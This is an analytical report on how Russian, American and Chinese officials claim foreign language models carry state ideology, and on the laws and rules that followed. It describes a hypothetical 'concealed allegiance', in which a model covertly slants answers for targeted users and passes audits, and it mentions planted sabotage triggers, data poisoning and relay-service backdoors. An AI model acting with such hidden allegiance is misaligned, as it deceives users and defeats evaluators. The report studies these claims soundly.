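# State claims that foreign language models carry ideological loyalty, and how governments respond

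## What it means to say a language model is loyal to a state

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text; ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's GigaChat each run on one. Several governments hold that a model from another country passes that country's values or interests on to users through its answers. This report calls that alleged tendency ideological loyalty. Russian and American officials made similar charges against foreign models in November 2026. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China released a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote that a company that adopts a model brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it", and that increasingly "those developers answer to Beijing". On 26 November, President Vladimir Putin spoke at AI Journey,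 a yearly Moscow conference hosted by Sber, the bank that makes GigaChat. He said that a model trained on alien values "imperceptibly suggests" them to millions of people and shapes "their consciousness and value code", as quoted in *Путин* (2026) by the state news agency RIA Novosti.

Calling a language model loyal to a state is a figure of speech, since a model has no citizenship and takes no oath. The phrase covers several different accusations, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how political positions get into a model's answers.

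### How political values get into a model's answers

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, to minimise the sum of −log p over the collection, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or fair. If nine in ten passages describe an event as a liberation and one in ten as an occupation, the sum is smallest when the model gives the two words probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1 in similar contexts. But people choose the documents, and their choice of languages, newspapers and websites has political effects, whether or not anyone wants them.

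After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. This stage shapes the model's tone, how it handles contested subjects, and which questions it declines to answer. If raters mark down every answer that criticizes a government, or every answer that praises it, the model will learn to stop giving such answers.

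A chatbot's provider can also shape its answers in two other ways, without changing the model's parameters. It can place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It can also run filters, separate programs that check the question or the finished answer and block or replace it. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) write that design choices may build in an ideology "intentionally or inadvertently", including the selection of training data, post-training, system prompts and other guardrails, and the model's architecture.

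Which layers reach a user depends on how the user gets the model. A hosted service runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can quickly change the instructions and filters for every user. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A downloaded copy retains the effects of pretraining and post-training on the weights but does not include the developer's filters. The new owner can rename the model or train it further to produce a derivative model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's account of the House report, Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on infrastructure in the United States, and one of its assistants handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a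 day. Those guests and hosts are using a model of Chinese origin on a service that no Chinese company hosts.

The difference also complicates audits, which are studies that put the same questions to several models and compare the answers. An audit can find heavy censorship in a developer's app and much less in the weights the same developer gives away.

### Three readings of loyalty

Suppose a user asks a language model which country Crimea belongs to. Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014, but most governments still regard it as Ukrainian. The invented answers below each show a different thing an official might mean by calling a model disloyal or foreign-minded.

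In the mildest sense, called *reflected values*, a model's answers reflect the texts and people it learned from. A model trained mostly on English text answers that Crimea is Ukrainian territory under Russian occupation, while one trained mostly on Russian newspapers answers that Crimea is a region of Russia, which it rejoined after a referendum. Nobody has to instruct either model to answer that way. Buyl and colleagues found something similar when they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. The ratings varied with the language of the prompt. Descriptions prompted in Russian were relatively critical of the West, and those prompted in Chinese were relatively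 positive about figures friendly to the People's Republic.

*Enforced positions*, by contrast, are deliberate. The law or the developer's own policy requires the model to make certain statements or leave them out. For example, a model might answer questions about Crimea by saying that the peninsula is an inseparable part of the Russian Federation, in nearly the same words however the user phrases the question, or it might refuse to discuss the subject. Omission is harder to spot than refusal, because a fluent answer may describe the referendum without mentioning that Russian troops already controlled the peninsula when it took place. A Western developer whose guidelines require every answer to affirm Ukrainian sovereignty would also be enforcing a position. One can often look up enforced positions, since laws and some company guidelines are public.

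The most serious accusation is *concealed allegiance*, in which the model acts for its maker in ways that users cannot see. For example, such a model might give a tester who asks about Crimea an even account of the Russian and Ukrainian positions. If a user's earlier messages show that she drafts sanctions policy for a third country, it might give her the same outline but include only the weaker half of Ukraine's legal case, and add that sanctions have rarely worked. Each answer would seem fair by itself, so the pattern would show up only in a comparison across many users. The House committees allow for this possibility when they write that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The possibility is a reason to test for such behaviour, but it isn't evidence that any model does it. A clean audit does little to settle the question, because a model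 that hid its allegiance well would also pass.

Officials switch between these readings, sometimes within a paragraph. Putin's sentence about alien values describes reflected values, as does Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin's remark, in TASS's *Russia’s GigaChat, Western ChatGPT reflect divergent worldviews* (2024), that the two chatbots have "a different understanding of good and evil". Putin's word "imperceptibly" need not imply a conspiracy, since users fail to notice most background assumptions, including those in their own newspapers. Elsewhere in the same speech, according to Kommersant's *Путин* (2026), he warned of outsiders who start to use a program covertly and in their own interests, which describes concealed allegiance. The American chairmen begin with the developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", which are reflected values, and in the next sentence describe developers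 who answer to Beijing, which suggests enforcement. Proof of one would not establish the others. If a model calls Crimea Ukrainian because its training text did, that does not show that it is working for anyone.

### The argument as a chain of premises

Whichever reading a government has in mind, it needs several steps to get from there to a ban, a content rule or a national model (a model built or adapted at home with state backing). Written out, the argument has five premises:

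1. The model leans, which is to say that its answers measurably favour one country, government or political position.
2. The lean comes from the model's country of origin.
3. Users' views move with the lean.
4. The movement is large enough to justify a response by the state.
5. The response that the state chooses reduces it.

Putin's speech covers nearly all of this in a few sentences, from alien values in the training to models shaping how millions of people think. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) reports that he ended by calling for Russian models to be trained on domestic values and for public bodies and cultural institutions to digitise more training material. He also said that this year had brought scientific confirmation of what had been an intuitive fear. *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети* (Telyashev,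 2026) reports this claim without naming a study. What such a study measured matters, because research can confirm that a model has an ideological leaning without finding anything about its users.

The argument needs all five premises, and each could be false even if the others are true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should think it about 33 per cent likely that all five are true (0.8 to the fifth power).

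A model's ideological lean is always relative to something. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the overall average from each group's scores, so their comparison shows how Russian, Chinese, Arab and Western models differ from one another, but not which of them is in the middle. They regard this as a virtue because they consider neutrality culturally defined. The result is awkward for a government, because it is much easier to support the claim that foreign models differ from its own than the claim that foreign models are slanted and its own are not.

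Their results also show how a model's lean might be real but not tied to its country of origin. The answers varied most along a dimension running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variance. Answers to prompts in Western languages lay towards the progressive end, so the language of the question mattered as well as the maker's location. Among American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok stood at opposite ends of the range. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was relatively more supportive of China and Russia, and Alibaba's of the United States and Europe. Companies under the same government can evidently produce models with quite different politics. Region also made a difference beyond that of language, which Buyl and colleagues take as a sign that developers' design choices matter, but they did not try to identify the causes,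 and they tested models from 2024.

A lean that "comes from the country" may come from the society, through its books, websites and raters, or from the state. Russia's complaint about alien values would still hold if the lean came from the English-language internet and no official in Washington ever gave an instruction. The American complaint that developers answer to Beijing requires much more evidence than a difference between Chinese and English text.

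Political bias in a model's answers does not necessarily change anyone's mind. People may distrust the chatbot, already agree with it, or never ask it about politics. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies in the House inquiry used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Such tasks give a model few occasions to discuss political subjects such as Taiwan.

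Whether a change of views is large enough to act on depends partly on facts, such as how many people ask political questions, how long the effect lasts and what else those people read. Buyl and colleagues worry most about places where one or a few models dominate a language or region, since the whole body of available text might then drift. The answer also depends on political judgement, because two governments could accept the same measurements and still disagree about how much influence a state should tolerate before it restricts what its citizens can use.

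Lastly, the remedy may not work. Banning a foreign app does not remove the model's downloadable weights. A model presented as national but derived from a foreign one may keep part of the foreign lean. Or the remedy may replace the foreign lean with a domestic one, and whether that counts as success depends on what the state wanted. Kommersant reports Putin saying that Russia should preserve its identity and also prove the advantage of its own values, so he was not calling for neutral models there.

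### Value risks, data risks and supply risks

Governments usually raise concerns about a foreign model's values alongside other dangers. *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, presents Putin's speech as a warning about both Russia's security and its values. Besides alien values and covert use, he spoke of a day when someone abroad presses a button "and everything stops working", and recalled that foreign partners had left and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position. The American chairmen likewise raised the developers' influence together with commercial dependence and the misuse of Chinese models for cyberattacks. These are different kinds of danger, and a measure against one may do nothing about the others.

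| Risk | What goes wrong | Does it need a political lean? | If the user runs downloaded weights at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Answers favour another country's positions | Yes | The lean comes with the weights, though the user can try to train it out |
| Data | The provider, or a government with power over it, reads what users type | No | Text can stay on the user's own machines |
| Sabotage | The model writes insecure code, or misbehaves on a signal that its maker planted | No | A planted behaviour comes with the weights |
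| Supply | The provider or its government cuts off access or changes the terms | No | The existing copy keeps working; later versions may never arrive |

In Airbnb's case, running Qwen on American infrastructure can keep guests' messages away from Chinese servers, and nobody in China can switch off the copy Airbnb already has. Any ideological slant in Qwen remains unless Airbnb's own training removed it. The supply risk is smaller but still exists. The House committees point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

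Sabotage and concealed allegiance are easy to confuse because both would depend on behaviour that a maker has hidden in a model's weights. Sabotage damages a system, and engineers can look for flaws in the code a model has written, but concealed allegiance influences people's opinions, where it is much less clear what a flaw would look like.

A state that fears losing access to foreign models has sufficient reason to pay for a national one, even if every foreign model is even-handed. A government's decision to build its own model is therefore weak evidence that it has found bias in foreign models, or that it has looked for any.

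## Russia: foreign models as a threat to national values

Russian leaders had been making this case for three years when Putin spoke in November 2026. They first complained that foreign systems leave Russia out, then argued that the issue was one of national sovereignty. Part of their case became law in July 2026.

### The speeches

*‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, recounts Putin's AI Journey speech of November 2023, in which he argued that some Western search engines work selectively. He said that a machine with only English-language data may treat Russia's science, music and literature as if they did not exist. He described this as the cancellation of Russian culture, said that the same could happen to other cultures, and called it a form of xenophobia that a machine can pick up from Western standards.

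A model could plausibly neglect Russian culture without anyone intending it. Subjects that rarely appear in the pretraining text contribute little to the training loss, so a model can reach a low loss while knowing almost nothing about Russian chamber music. Putin's proposed response that year was fairly open. He argued that banning a technology only moves its development to other countries, and he wanted Russian models to reflect the culture of the whole world, with traditional values as their basis.

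Prime Minister Mishustin went further at a forum in Almaty, Kazakhstan, in February 2024, claiming that foreign models have a different morality, a more serious charge than ignorance of Russia. According to TASS, he said that an AI's way of thinking "depends on the training data set" and reflects its country of origin. He concluded that Russia should use models that suit its national interest for critically important fields such as science, medicine and industry. His concern about morality applies to some uses in these fields more than others, since a model needs some view of right and wrong to advise on end-of-life care but not to schedule a blast furnace.

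In December 2024 Putin shifted his argument from the data to the people who build AI systems. According to the Kremlin's transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (President of Russia, 2024), he listed Russia's own research capacity as a condition of its "worldview sovereignty" because humans still set the principles of AI and have their own values, language, history and national interests. This reasoning applies to the staff who write a developer's guidelines and rate its model's answers, as well as to the choice of training documents. He said Russia must therefore build the technology itself, with any willing partners, and that its developers should draw on Russian philosophers, religious thinkers, historians and linguists.

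Later in the same speech, he offered to help other countries create models in their own languages. He said the algorithms must be "clear, open, and unbiased" and must also take account of each civilisation's history and traditions. These requirements seem to conflict, unless "unbiased" means only that a model does not favour another civilisation.

According to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*, Putin said in his November 2025 speech that models produce enormous amounts of new data and have become one of the main tools for spreading information. He said they can therefore influence people's worldviews and eventually shape "the semantic space of entire countries", by which he seems to have meant the meanings and associations that a society shares. He called this a matter of "value-based sovereignty" and wanted Russian specialists to supervise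 the country's models at every stage, including tests of the finished product.

Some evidence supports the claim about volume. Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, an economic research institute in Moscow, cites research from Imperial College London and Stanford which found that by mid-2025 about 35 per cent of new websites contained text that AI had written or reworked. The figure does not show whose values the text carried. Chernovol cites it to support a different concern, that models get worse when they train on one another's output.

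In November 2026 Putin described the training of Russian models as a question of the sovereignty of "our thinking" as well as of technology, Kommersant reported. One of his proposals was much milder. Charter 97, a Belarusian opposition site, quotes him as saying that citizens should be able to choose between AI models, including Russian ones, instead of finding a single foreign app already installed on a device. Under this proposal, people could still choose ChatGPT, even if it carried foreign values. Charter 97 suspects that he was hinting at devices with Russian models preinstalled.

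### What the speeches assume

The speeches make a better argument together than any one of them does alone. The combined argument is that no model can be free of values, because its training text and its makers come from a particular country or a group of countries, such as "the West". Millions of users absorb those values little by little, without noticing. A people that cannot build and supervise its own models therefore lets foreigners shape part of its future outlook, even if those foreigners mean no harm.

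A defender could add that chatbot answers are harder to scrutinise than foreign television because they are private and differ from user to user. A television channel shows everyone the same programme, so its critics can watch it and reply. With chatbots, a government that waited for proof of a change in public attitudes might act too late. This argument for precaution would apply equally to a French or Nigerian government considering the same American models.

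The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that a model's values come from somewhere to the claim that they come from a country. Mishustin spoke of a Western worldview as though ChatGPT's makers and their competitors all shared it, but Buyl and colleagues found Google's and xAI's models at opposite ends of the range they measured. The speeches also offer little evidence that foreign models affect their users. Putin's address of December 2024 contains no example of a foreign model's answer and no figure for how many Russians use such models.

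Putin's speeches also differ on what a Russian model is for. In 2023 he wanted one that reflected the wisdom of all civilisations. By 2026 he wanted Russia to prove the advantage of its own values. A developer could try to meet the first aim by adding neglected material to the training text, but the second calls for a model that favours Russian values.

### Values as a security matter

Russian state documents described values as something an enemy could attack years before ChatGPT appeared. According to Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, the Military Doctrine of 2014 lists as a military threat any information activity that aims to undermine "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions", especially among the young (*AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

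In 2022 Putin issued a decree listing "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", including life, dignity, patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The decree also names the United States and other "unfriendly countries" as threats to these values, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). Because the doctrine and the decree are official policy, an official who hears that a foreign model has foreign values may think of defence before education.

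Varfolomeeva dates the change to December 2011, when tens of thousands of people gathered on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square to protest against fraud in the parliamentary elections. She thinks Putin concluded that Western values had become a means of destabilising his government. She also cites *Military Thought*, a journal overseen by the Defence Ministry, where officers wrote in 2023 about a "mental sphere" in which values and collective identity form. Three serving officers wrote that cognitive warfare aims to undermine trust in state institutions and social processes by changing how people think. Another article treated shaping future officers' worldview as a military skill. From this she infers that the AI proposal of March 2026 was a further step in a long campaign to make Russians more resistant to outside influence, while Russia works to erode shared identity in other countries.

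Her evidence shows that Russian officers think of values as a battlefield, but it gives weaker support for a link to AI policy. Articles in a military journal are not doctrine, even if the journal has official backing, and none of the passages she quotes is about language models. She concedes that doctrine rarely leads directly to coordinated action, and that institutions with a common outlook might arrive at the same policies without central direction.

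The government dropped the bill's measures against foreign models in June, after businesses complained. This also counts against the strongest version of her reading, published in May, because if military doctrine had been driving the policy, one would expect the government to give up those measures last.

### How the bill lost its ban

The Ministry of Digital Development published the first draft, which had 21 articles and dealt with AI in general, in mid-March 2026. Only Russian citizens could have developed models with the new status of "sovereign" or "national", and they would have had to train them only on data of Russian origin. The draft also included a stricter category of "trusted" models, which the authorities planned to approve for government systems and critical infrastructure.

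Accounts differ on how Russia's AI bill would have treated foreign models. The law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a ban on "cross-border AI solutions". Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, drawing on the newspaper Izvestia, describes provisions that would have allowed the government to ban foreign models. The difference matters because ministers can hold a power for years without using it. Either approach would have departed sharply from Putin's 2023 argument against bans.

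Businesses objected that the bill would raise costs, delay new products and push development abroad. They also pointed out that no Russian model met all the criteria for sovereignty, because all of them used foreign components and open datasets. Experts at the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation separately found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright.

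A version from May kept the "trusted" category and added an incentive. According to www1.ru (2026), citing Kommersant's account of the text, "sovereign" and "national" models could train on state data after approval from the FSB (the domestic security service) and FSTEC (the agency responsible for the technical protection of information).

In June the drafters shortened the bill considerably, to 13 articles, renamed it "On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies" and confined it to large general-purpose models. They removed the "trusted" category, the power to ban foreign models and the requirement for purely Russian training data. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that businesses would stay free to choose whatever technology suited them. Experts told Izvestia that a ban would have shut down working products, because many Russian services run on open foreign models such as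 DeepSeek.

Russia may not have abandoned the idea of restricting foreign models for good. According to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), the drafters left cross-border models, liability and copyright to be regulated by later subordinate acts. In mid-July, the Russian law firm Firm.One still listed a bill with the March title among the federal laws being worked on.

The State Duma, the lower house, passed the bill's first reading on 7 July and its second and third on 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). The upper house approved it on 17 July, as Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported. Putin then signed it, and the official portal published the text on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Atlantic Council gives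 26 July as the date of the signature.

Losing the data requirement may have weakened the argument about values more than losing the ban did. Putin in 2023 and Mishustin in 2024 both attributed a model's outlook to its training text. The first draft of the law addressed this crudely, by requiring Russian text. Chernovol notes that the law as passed allows even a "sovereign" model to learn from foreign data, which he considers important for maintaining the quality of Russian models. In November 2026, Putin called for museums, institutes and public bodies to digitise more material, which addresses the same problem by adding Russian text instead of excluding foreign text.

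### What the law requires

The law applies to "large foundation models". To qualify, a model must perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to a person's, serve as a basis for other software, suit many different tasks and contain at least one billion parameters. A model must meet all four conditions, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) by the law firm Pepeliaev Group. Chernovol gives the example of a bank's program for assessing borrowers, which the law doesn't cover even though the program's mistakes can hurt people.

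One billion parameters is a low threshold. A model of that size, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up about two gigabytes and will run on a good phone. Denuo notes that Russian businesses already use models of three billion parameters and above. In practice the definition covers more or less every general-purpose chatbot, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but most of the law's duties and benefits apply to the two special categories.

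| | "Sovereign" model | "National" model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian legal entity under Russian control | The same |
| Control of development | The developer does the work at every stage of the model's life | The developer sets and changes the essential characteristics, from a list that the government will draw up |
| Foreign components | No | Yes, under an open-source licence |
| Repeatable from scratch | Yes, including training | No such rule |
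| Foreign training data | Yes | Yes |
| Where it answers and stores data | Data centres in Russia that Russian entities own | The same |
| Values | The state must confirm compliance | The same |

"Russian control" means that the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship holds more than 50 per cent of the votes. Denuo, Firm.One and Pepeliaev Group agree on this in substance. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, instead describe a company in which Russia's regions own at least half the capital. That definition would exclude private Russian companies. The other three guides' wording is more detailed and, as Denuo points out, leaves room for a foreign partner with a minority stake.

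The two categories differ most in their rules on repeatability. A "sovereign" developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including the training and the starting values of the parameters, which a company that begins with somebody else's trained weights cannot do. A "national" developer can further train an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen. A source in the Russian IT industry told the business outlet RBC in June that Sberbank's model would count as "sovereign" and Yandex's as "national".

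The data-centre rule reduces the data and supply risks but does not change the model's values. The "national" category therefore admits models built on foreign weights, and relies on the developer's further training and the state's values check to address any ideological bias in those weights.

Developers have reason to want either status because the state will support only these two categories. According to Firm.One, the support is meant under the law to promote technological independence and preserve traditional values. Developers can also, without infringing copyright, train on copyrighted works that are freely available to the public. In return, they must secure the model, set rules for its operation and keep technical documentation.

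The government may also name cases in which only "sovereign" or "national" models are allowed. The explanatory note mentions sensitive areas such as state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list could be longer. Grigorenko said the criteria were meant to "mark" Russian AI so that the state could support it and encourage its use in critically important areas.

The main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on the two categories and the government's power to require them start on 1 March 2027, so no model can hold either status before then. A system that already contains a large model on that date has until 1 September 2032 to comply if it processes and stores its data in Russia.

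Foreign models remain legal outside those cases. A company that enters customers' details into one may break personal data rules, but that risk existed before this law. In his speeches, Putin described a danger to millions of ordinary users, but the law's strongest power applies to software that ministries and other sensitive bodies run. The law changes nothing for a student who asks an American chatbot about the collapse of the Soviet Union.

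### The values check

The law's general principles include "consideration and respect" for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values, alongside human rights and technological independence. For "sovereign" or "national" status, the law is stricter and requires the state to confirm that the model complies with Russian law and with those values. A model that sympathetically explained why many people choose not to have children, and then set out the official Russian view, might well satisfy the principle of respect, but whether it complied with the values would depend on the examiner.

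The law does not say who will examine the models and leaves the procedure to the government. Chernovol wrote in the summer that neither the criteria nor the body that would apply them had been settled. Developers therefore could not tell in advance whether their models would pass, and he saw a risk of wide discretion and corruption. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch, complaining more generally that the law gives the government too much authority.

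In April 2026 Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister of digital development, called for built-in censorship of both users' questions and models' answers, with some questions blocked. His ministry wrote the bill, which was still in preparation at the time, so his statement shows the ministry's thinking but is not a legal requirement. According to the Atlantic Council, which reports the remark, the law itself contains no list of forbidden prompts and does not dictate answers on sensitive subjects.

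Filters of that kind would do little to address the concern raised in the speeches. They sit outside the model and work best on topics that someone has anticipated, so even strict filters could leave a foreign model's outlook almost unchanged. A filter can stop a question about Crimea before it reaches the model, but it cannot easily catch a slight preference for individual choice over family duty in advice about careers, elderly parents or moving abroad. Such a preference is much closer to what Putin meant by values that a model suggests imperceptibly.

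A serious test would have to look at ordinary answers, and the official list of values makes those hard to judge. Suppose examiners put the same set of questions to each model, and one question is from a woman whose husband hits her and who wants to know whether to leave. The list includes life and dignity but also a strong family, so it could support either urging her to go or urging her to save the marriage. The examiners would have to rank the values, then decide how many wrong answers a model may give before it fails.

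They would also have to decide what to test, because the same weights can pass with one system prompt and fail with another. Developers also update their models often, so a certificate issued in March may not cover the version in use in June. The government could require a new check for each version, which would be slow, or trust developers to report important changes.

Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first implementing rules in autumn 2026, and Chernovol expects the detailed rules by March 2027. According to the state broadcaster RT, Putin said in his November speech that Russia must set its own requirements for the "safety, quality and behaviour" of its foundation models. He also proposed updating the national AI strategy, with a 2036 horizon.

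## China: foreign models as a channel for hostile ideology

China began regulating chatbots' answers in August 2023, three years before Russia's law took effect. Yet Chinese officials accuse foreign models of carrying foreign values less often than Putin does. Chinese academics make that accusation openly. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, has warned about AI and ideology in each of the past three years, but mostly about people who misuse AI. Its complaints about foreign models concern leaked data and hacking.

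### The ministry's warnings

*China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024), a report in the Party-owned newspaper Global Times, summarises a warning the ministry issued in October 2024. The ministry wrote that AI recommendation systems study users' habits and can trap them in "filter bubbles", and that hostile forces abroad might exploit these systems for "ideological infiltration" of Chinese internet users. A recommendation system chooses which existing videos or articles to show someone and need not generate any text. Most people in China use recommendation systems that belong to Chinese companies, so the warning applies better to outsiders who manipulate domestic apps than to ChatGPT.

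In July 2025 China's state security ministry warned that biased data or deliberately manipulated algorithms can produce "ideologically skewed content", according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). It said hostile forces could use such content to incite unrest, especially early in a sensitive incident, when emotions run high and reliable information is scarce. The ministry's examples were fake videos and large networks of online accounts that stir up arguments about gender and labour disputes, though the warning could also apply to foreign chatbots. The article mentioned a foreign model in connection with a data leak, in which a fault in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's chats and, in some cases, their names and payment addresses.

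Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks of AI in the internet regulator's magazine in September 2026, and put political and ideological security first. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he described hostile forces using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. The Chinese text, excerpted in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), uses the terms "public-opinion war" and "cognitive war" for this. In this passage Chen blames the people who use AI, and they could use a Chinese model as easily as an American one.

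Chen discussed foreign models under two other headings. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking is becoming easier, though Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he did not allege that anyone had used either against China. He also complained that careless users send sensitive information abroad by entering it into foreign AI products.

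Chen cites more than 500 million users and 140 trillion tokens a day to show how far AI has spread. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, the length of two or three novels, so software must be processing most of them. The figures show that the industry is large, but not how many people ask a chatbot about politics, let alone a foreign chatbot.

The ministry had an obvious occasion to raise the ideology of foreign models in June 2026, when it warned about relay services, which resell access to models, including American ones that Chinese customers cannot buy directly. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*, which carries a South China Morning Post report, the ministry said that some operators store customers' data without proper encryption, so sensitive information could leak or be sold. It also said that some platforms contain backdoors, hidden ways past security controls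 that could be used to steal accounts and watch developers' devices, and that operators could replace the expensive model a customer has paid for with a cheaper one. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms and protect their data.

None of these complaints is about the models' output on China. The omission is only moderate evidence of the ministry's priorities, because the customers are largely developers who want help with code, and a warning about American views on Taiwan would have made little sense to them. Still, relay services are one of the main ways foreign models reach people in mainland China, and the ministry treated them as a data risk.

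### The academic case against ChatGPT

Scholars have been more direct. *A Reshaped World?*, an article by researchers at Huaqiao University in Fujian, treats ChatGPT as a new source of "discursive power", roughly the power to set the terms of discussion. They write that whoever can set a model's algorithms holds this power, because they can influence what goes into the model and what it tends to produce. They consider the resulting infiltration harder to notice than earlier kinds.

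In their account, a user's questions to a chatbot reveal his interests, his manner of speaking and perhaps his identity. A state could use many such conversations to profile social groups and give each group propaganda in a style it already finds familiar. Ideological subversion would then change from "indiscriminate delivery" to something "precise and differentiated". This accusation of concealed allegiance is more specific than anything in Putin's speeches.

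The article offers little evidence that anyone has done this. Its examples of slanted answers are that ChatGPT played down the contributions of Black women and sometimes belittled certain political figures, which the researchers attribute to prejudice in internet text that developers cannot fully remove. They then argue that countries with a dominant position in data could insert malicious material on purpose, but examples of American prejudice in American text do not show that any state has done so.

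Three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, tried to list the routes by which ChatGPT spreads values. Li, Huang and Gu (2024), in *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, name four:

- *Data feeding*, which seems to mean the choice of text that the model learns from.
- *Showing weakness*, presumably the chatbot's habit of apologising and admitting its limits, which could make a user less wary.
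- *Self-optimisation*, or improvement through use, which could make the answers more persuasive over time.
- *Linguistic landscape*, a term that linguists use for the language people see around them, such as shop signs and notices. Applied to a chatbot, it suggests that a user gradually gets used to the model's vocabulary.

They add three ways the values become entrenched after entering: implicit education, in which people absorb a view without being taught it; a division within knowledge; and "de-practicalisation", a loss of contact with practice. In Chinese Marxism, practice is the test of truth, so the worry may be that people who get their knowledge from a chatbot stop checking it against experience.

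The second route is the most original because it would make any ideological lean more effective without increasing it. An experimenter could measure this effect by giving people the same argument with and without an apology. Li, Huang and Gu describe their method as descriptive research, so they identify possible mechanisms but don't estimate their strength. They want the work to help "intelligence collection and public opinion control work", and one of their three principles for a response is to meet the infiltration "tit for tat".

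Wang (2024), in *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能诱发意识形态风险的机制、逻辑与治理*, gives a simpler account, in which ideological risk starts in the data, worsens through the algorithms and spreads beyond the model. She attributes what she calls "digital colonisation" to the logic of capital. On that account, a company, Chinese or foreign, could undermine socialist ideology merely by pursuing profit, without any help from the US government. Liu Weibing (2024), in *人工智能时代意识形态风险的生成逻辑与科学防范*, focuses even less on foreign models. He discusses ideological risk from AI in general, and lists infiltration of values alongside filter bubbles, opaque algorithms and the logic of capital. Most of the risks he describes would apply to Baidu as much as to OpenAI.

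### The complaint about Tibet

A more concrete accusation appeared in August 2025, after the ministry published an article on polluted training data. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou Shuo, 2025), a China Daily report, describes the ministry's warning that false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints contaminate the text from which models learn. The ministry cited research in which only 0.01 per cent of false text in the training data raised harmful outputs by 11.2 per cent. If that is a relative increase, a model that previously gave 100 harmful answers in a test would give about 111.

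The complaint about foreign models came not from the ministry but from Zhang Xi, a professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications whom the newspaper interviewed. Zhang warned of adversaries who deliberately put content contrary to core socialist values (the official list that includes patriotism and harmony) into training data. As an example, he said foreign-developed models had generated separatist content about Tibet, which Chinese officials call Xizang in English. The newspaper did not name the models or quote their answers.

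Even if Zhang described the answers accurately, they would be evidence that the model reflected values in its training data, not that anyone had poisoned it, as Zhang alleged. English-language books and websites contain much material sympathetic to Tibetan independence, and a model can learn from it without anyone having planted it. Shen Yang of Tsinghua University, whom Zou Shuo also interviewed, thought that people do try to manipulate AI on sensitive topics, but usually in isolation rather than in coordination.

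Zhang also said that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of the world's large-model datasets. If so, a Chinese company that trains on the same global text faces much the same problem as an American one, and a ban on foreign chatbots would not solve it. The Chinese government has instead applied its content rules to every model that serves the public, wherever the model was developed.

### The rules for a public chatbot

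The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires those who provide or use generative AI to uphold core socialist values. The Party lists twelve of these, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, patriotism and friendliness.

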